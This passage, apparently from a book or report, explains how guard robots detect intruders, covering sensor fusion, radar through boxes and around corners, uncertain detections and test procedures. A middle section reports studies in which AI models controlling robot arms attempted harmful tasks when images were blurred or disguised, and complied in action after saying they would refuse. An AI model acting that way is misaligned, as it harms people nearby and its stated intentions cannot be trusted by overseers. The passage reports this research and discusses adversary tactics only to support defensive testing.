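Sensor fusion is another way to avoid depending on one person detector. Suppose a robot has an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a radar, each of which misses 20% of intruders and raises a false alarm on 5% of nights. The designer still has to choose how many sensors must respond before the robot raises an alarm.

If the three sensors' errors are independent, a robot that raises an alarm when any of them responds misses an intruder in 0.2³ = 0.8% of approaches, but raises a false alarm on 14.3% of nights. A robot that requires all three to respond raises almost no false alarms, but misses nearly half of the intruders.

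The last column of the table shows what happens when the sensors share a blind spot. Each sensor still misses 20% of intruders overall, but the blind spot makes all three fail in 10% of approaches. In the other 90%, each sensor independently misses one intruder in nine.

| Sensors that must respond | Nights with a false alarm | Intruders missed, independent errors | Intruders missed, shared blind spot |
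|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three | 0.01% | 48.8% | 36.8% |

If errors are independent, requiring two sensors out of three is better in both respects than relying on one. The shared blind spot removes most of the benefit of the "any one" rule, raising its miss rate from 0.8% to 10.1%. Adding more sensors with the same blind spot could never bring that rate below 10%. An adversary who discovered the blind spot could use it on every approach and never be detected.

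The false-alarm figures in the table are also based on the optimistic assumption that the sensors err independently. A deer is large, warm and moving, so it could trigger all three sensors at once. Requiring the sensors to agree helps against glare or electrical noise, which usually affect only one of them.

Different sensors can easily end up with the same blind spot. Kramer and colleagues' rescue systems used different sensors but were all trained on the same examples of people, so they all failed on people lying down when those examples included no one lying down. The designer can avoid this by having at least one sensor trigger an alarm on movement or occupied space alone. The thermal safety sensor for factory robots, described earlier, similarly accepts either a human shape or movement.

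Carrying several sensors is also not enough if the software makes poor use of them, as the crash of Uber's test car showed.

A single physical condition can impair several sensors at once. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar. Cardboard blocks visible light, laser pulses and most of the heat radiation that a thermal camera measures, so the thermal camera records the temperature of the box, although someone inside may slowly warm it. Fog and cardboard affect radar much less, so adding radar to a camera is more useful than adding a second camera. RAND supports combining sensors for a similar reason.

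### Radar through boxes and around corners

*Seeing through boxes* (2026) suggests that radar could do more than track a moving box. It describes a system that uses 77-gigahertz radar to reconstruct the three-dimensional shape of objects inside a closed box. Radar signals from inside the box are noisy and low-resolution, so the system uses more accurate measurements of the outside to guide the reconstruction.

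The researchers tested objects, not people. Their system combines radar measurements from several viewpoints, so a guard robot would have to drive around the box or wait for the box to move. But the robot only needs to establish that the box contains something large or something that breathes, which doesn't require a detailed shape.

Radar should in principle be able to detect breathing. A 77-gigahertz radio wave is about 3.9 millimetres long. If a person's chest moves one millimetre towards the radar, the wave's round trip becomes two millimetres shorter, which shifts the returning wave by about half a cycle. A radar can measure much smaller shifts. The robot's own vibration would cause shifts of similar size, so the robot would probably have to stop first. Metal blocks radio waves, so the method would not work on someone inside a metal container.

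Radar can also help detect people who are out of view. *Non-Line-of-Sight 3D Reconstruction with Radar* (Lai, Lan and Zhao, 2025) presents HoloRadar, which uses a single radar to reconstruct what is around a corner. It relies on walls reflecting radio waves like mirrors. A painted wall scatters light because its surface is uneven on the scale of light waves, but radio waves are far longer than those bumps and so are not scattered in the same way.

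Suppose the radar's signal travels 3 metres to a wall, bounces, and travels another 4 metres to a person around the corner. The signal comes back from the direction of the wall with a range of 7 metres, as if the person were standing 4 metres behind it. HoloRadar sharpens the radar data and separates reflections that took different paths. It then traces each path back through its bounces to calculate where the person really is.

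Penn Engineering's *Robots That Can See Around Corners Using Radio Signals and AI* (2026) reports that a mobile robot with HoloRadar reconstructed walls, corridors and hidden people in indoor tests. According to Popular Science, the robot navigated three corners and consistently detected the researchers hiding behind them. The signals travelled around the corners, not "through walls" as the magazine puts it. Neither account gives a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, and three corners are too few to estimate either.

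HoloRadar addresses areas hidden from direct view rather than detector blind spots. It could warn a patrol robot about someone waiting around a corner, or a car about a child behind a building. It would have been less useful in the Marines' game, because an open traffic circle has few walls to reflect the signal. Penn Engineering notes that the team has not yet studied outdoor scenes, where distances are longer and more things move. The team intends HoloRadar to supplement lidar and other sensors.

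Manufacturers are starting to fit radar to humanoid robots as well. Stockhausen (2026), in *Der tote Winkel der Humanoiden*, describes a humanoid at a research factory in Stuttgart with an imaging radar from the local company Waveye in its chest. The aim is for such robots to detect people reliably enough to work in factories and warehouses. The installation shows that the radar fits into a humanoid, but not how many people it would detect.

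A safety stop is also more complicated for a humanoid. A wheeled vehicle can cut power to its motors and stand still, but a two-legged robot that did so might fall on the person it had just detected. It therefore has to detect people early enough to stop while keeping its balance.

### What a robot does when it can't tell

A robot will sometimes lack the information to decide whether a person is there, however many sensors it has. Most person detectors then report nothing, and the robot carries on as if the yard were empty. In recent experiments on a very different task, robot arms also carried on by default when they lacked the information they needed.

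In November 2026 Robocurve, a company that studies robot safety, published a set of trials called RoboSpoof in the paper *You Can't See Everything*. Five AI models took turns controlling a real two-armed robot. They received harmful instructions, such as to stab an object that turned out to be a baby doll, and the right response was always to refuse. ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) summarises the results in Japanese.

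*Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report, describes the set-up in more detail. Each model chose the robot's movements using images from three cameras, which were updated after every movement. The researchers ran 300 trials with clear images, 300 with blurred images and 300 with altered images, which showed the doll as an apple, for example. The real objects stayed the same throughout.

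| Images | Trials | Harmful attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 300 | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 300 | 263 | 88% |
| Altered to look harmless | 300 | 291 | 97% |

RoboSpoof tested whether the models refused harmful tasks, not whether they detected people, so 88% is not a miss rate for a guard robot. The figures also count attempts, not injuries. The containers were empty and the socket was not live. A separate AI model judged whether each run counted as an attempt.

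The increase with blurred images is still relevant to guarding, because blur removed the evidence of danger without adding any evidence of safety, and the models usually went ahead. Gemini 4 Argon attempted the task in 45% of the blurred trials, compared with 97% to 100% for the other four models. Its rate rose to 85% with altered images, which is less surprising because those images gave it a reason to think the task was safe.

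The researchers recommend safeguards that stop the robot when it has too little information, even if the user tells it to continue. Such a safeguard would have prevented many of the attempts with blurred images. It would also stop harmless tasks whenever the lens was dirty, so a fair test would include those tasks as well as the attempts. It would do little against altered images, because they look clear.

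One simple safeguard is to ask the model controlling a robot about any danger before the robot moves. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a low-cost robot arm and tested it on three hazardous household tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The control software repeatedly prompted it for the next movement towards the goal. The model had an option to give up, meant for impossible goals, but never used it to report a hazard.

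Grover then showed the model the same camera images before the first movement and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. The answers would have stopped all 15 hazardous tasks and none of the 15 harmless ones. With so few trials, the true miss rate and false-alarm rate could each be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The check also relies on the same images as the robot's movements, so blurred images might defeat it too.

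However, a model's answers to questions do not reliably predict how it will behave in a robot. *SayDo* (2026) gave six models the same eleven tasks in six settings, from a single chat question to continuous control of a simulated robot. The average rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A buyer who wants to know whether a vision-language model would report a suspicious box should therefore test it in the robot, as well as asking it about pictures.

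For a guard robot, the equivalent of Grover's extra question is a third answer. Besides "person" and "no person", the software needs to be able to report that it can't tell. The robot could then turn on a light, move to get a different view, or send a clip to an operator. Which response is worthwhile depends on its cost. If p is the probability that a person is there, L is the loss from missing that person and c is the cost of checking, the robot should check when

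p × L > c

Suppose a missed intrusion costs £10,000, an operator's time to view a clip costs 50p, and the check would find the person. The robot should then send a clip whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds 1 in 20,000. In the earlier illustration, one box in 10,000 concealed someone, so even a box that hadn't moved would justify a clip. Sending a guard for £50 would require a probability above 0.5%. Once the box has moved five metres, the probability is about 8%, which is high enough to send a guard.

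The robot also has to detect when its sensors have stopped working properly, which Tesla's software failed to do in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. One way is to place a few markers at known positions around the site and have the robot report a loss of visibility when it can't find a marker that should be in view. This would catch thick fog or a dirty lens, but not cases where the camera records a person clearly and the detector misses them.

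An adversary could also exploit a cautious robot by setting off harmless alerts night after night until the operators ignore them or the installer makes the robot less sensitive. Sites should treat a sudden run of unexplained alerts as a possible sign of an intruder, and investigate the cause before changing the settings.

### Testing a guard robot before relying on it

A single detection rate doesn't show a buyer how well a robot detects people who crawl or hide in costumes or boxes. Published test procedures for farm robots offer a better model. Under the *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) from ARRNet, a network that works on the regulation of agricultural robots, testers report detection rates for each scenario as well as overall. For each trial, they record whether the robot detected the target, at what distance and after how long, along with the angle, lighting and occlusion.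 Testers of guard robots should also record the person's posture, movement and covering.

A companion document, ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), covers what the robot does next. Testers record its reaction time, whether it stopped or steered away, and how much space was left. For a guard robot, they should record whether the alarm reached a person and how far away the intruder was at the time, because an alarm is of little use once the intruder is close enough to touch the robot.

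Each posture and covering needs many trials. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robot detects at least 99% of people who approach by crawling. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the chance of n detections in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, this chance must be 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The robot therefore has to detect 299 crawling people without a miss. The table shows how many trials the tester needs to support weaker claims, and how many more if the robot misses one person.

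| Claimed detection rate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

At five minutes each, 299 approaches take about 25 hours, so testing 12 tactics to this standard would take about 300 hours. A buyer might instead accept a claim of 95%, which needs about 60 hours for all 12. The trials also have to be reasonably independent. If the same man crawls across the same lawn 299 times in one afternoon, the result applies mainly to him, his clothes and that afternoon's weather. Testers should vary the people, clothing, routes, lighting and dates.

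The robot also needs to run at the same settings on nights without intruders, because a manufacturer could pass every detection test by setting it to raise an alarm for everything. These nights should include the foxes, wind and rain that the robot will meet in use. If it raises no false alarms in 30 nights, the true average could still be as high as one every ten nights, at 95% confidence.

None of these trials shows how the robot would respond to a tactic that nobody tried. Testing another 299 crawling people would make the estimate for crawling more precise but would give no information about people under boxes.

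To find untried tactics, the buyer needs people who are free to invent their own, as the Marines were. The manufacturer should lock the software and settings before the test, and the teams should include both people who don't know the system and people who know how the engineers trained it. Mixing in runs by people walking normally would provide the controls that the Marines' game lacked. When a team gets past the robot, testers can repeat its tactic enough times to measure how often the robot misses it. The manufacturer may then improve the detector by adding images of that tactic to the training data, but a new team should test the new version, because it will have been trained on the old team's best ideas.

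The results can also give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. Suppose several teams make 40 successful approaches using 15 different tactics, and eight of those tactics succeed only once. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of tactics seen once by the number of successes, which gives a chance of about 20% (8/40) that the next successful approach will use a new tactic. The estimate assumes that future intruders choose their tactics much as the teams did, so it would be too low for an intruder who has more time to prepare or knows more about the robot.
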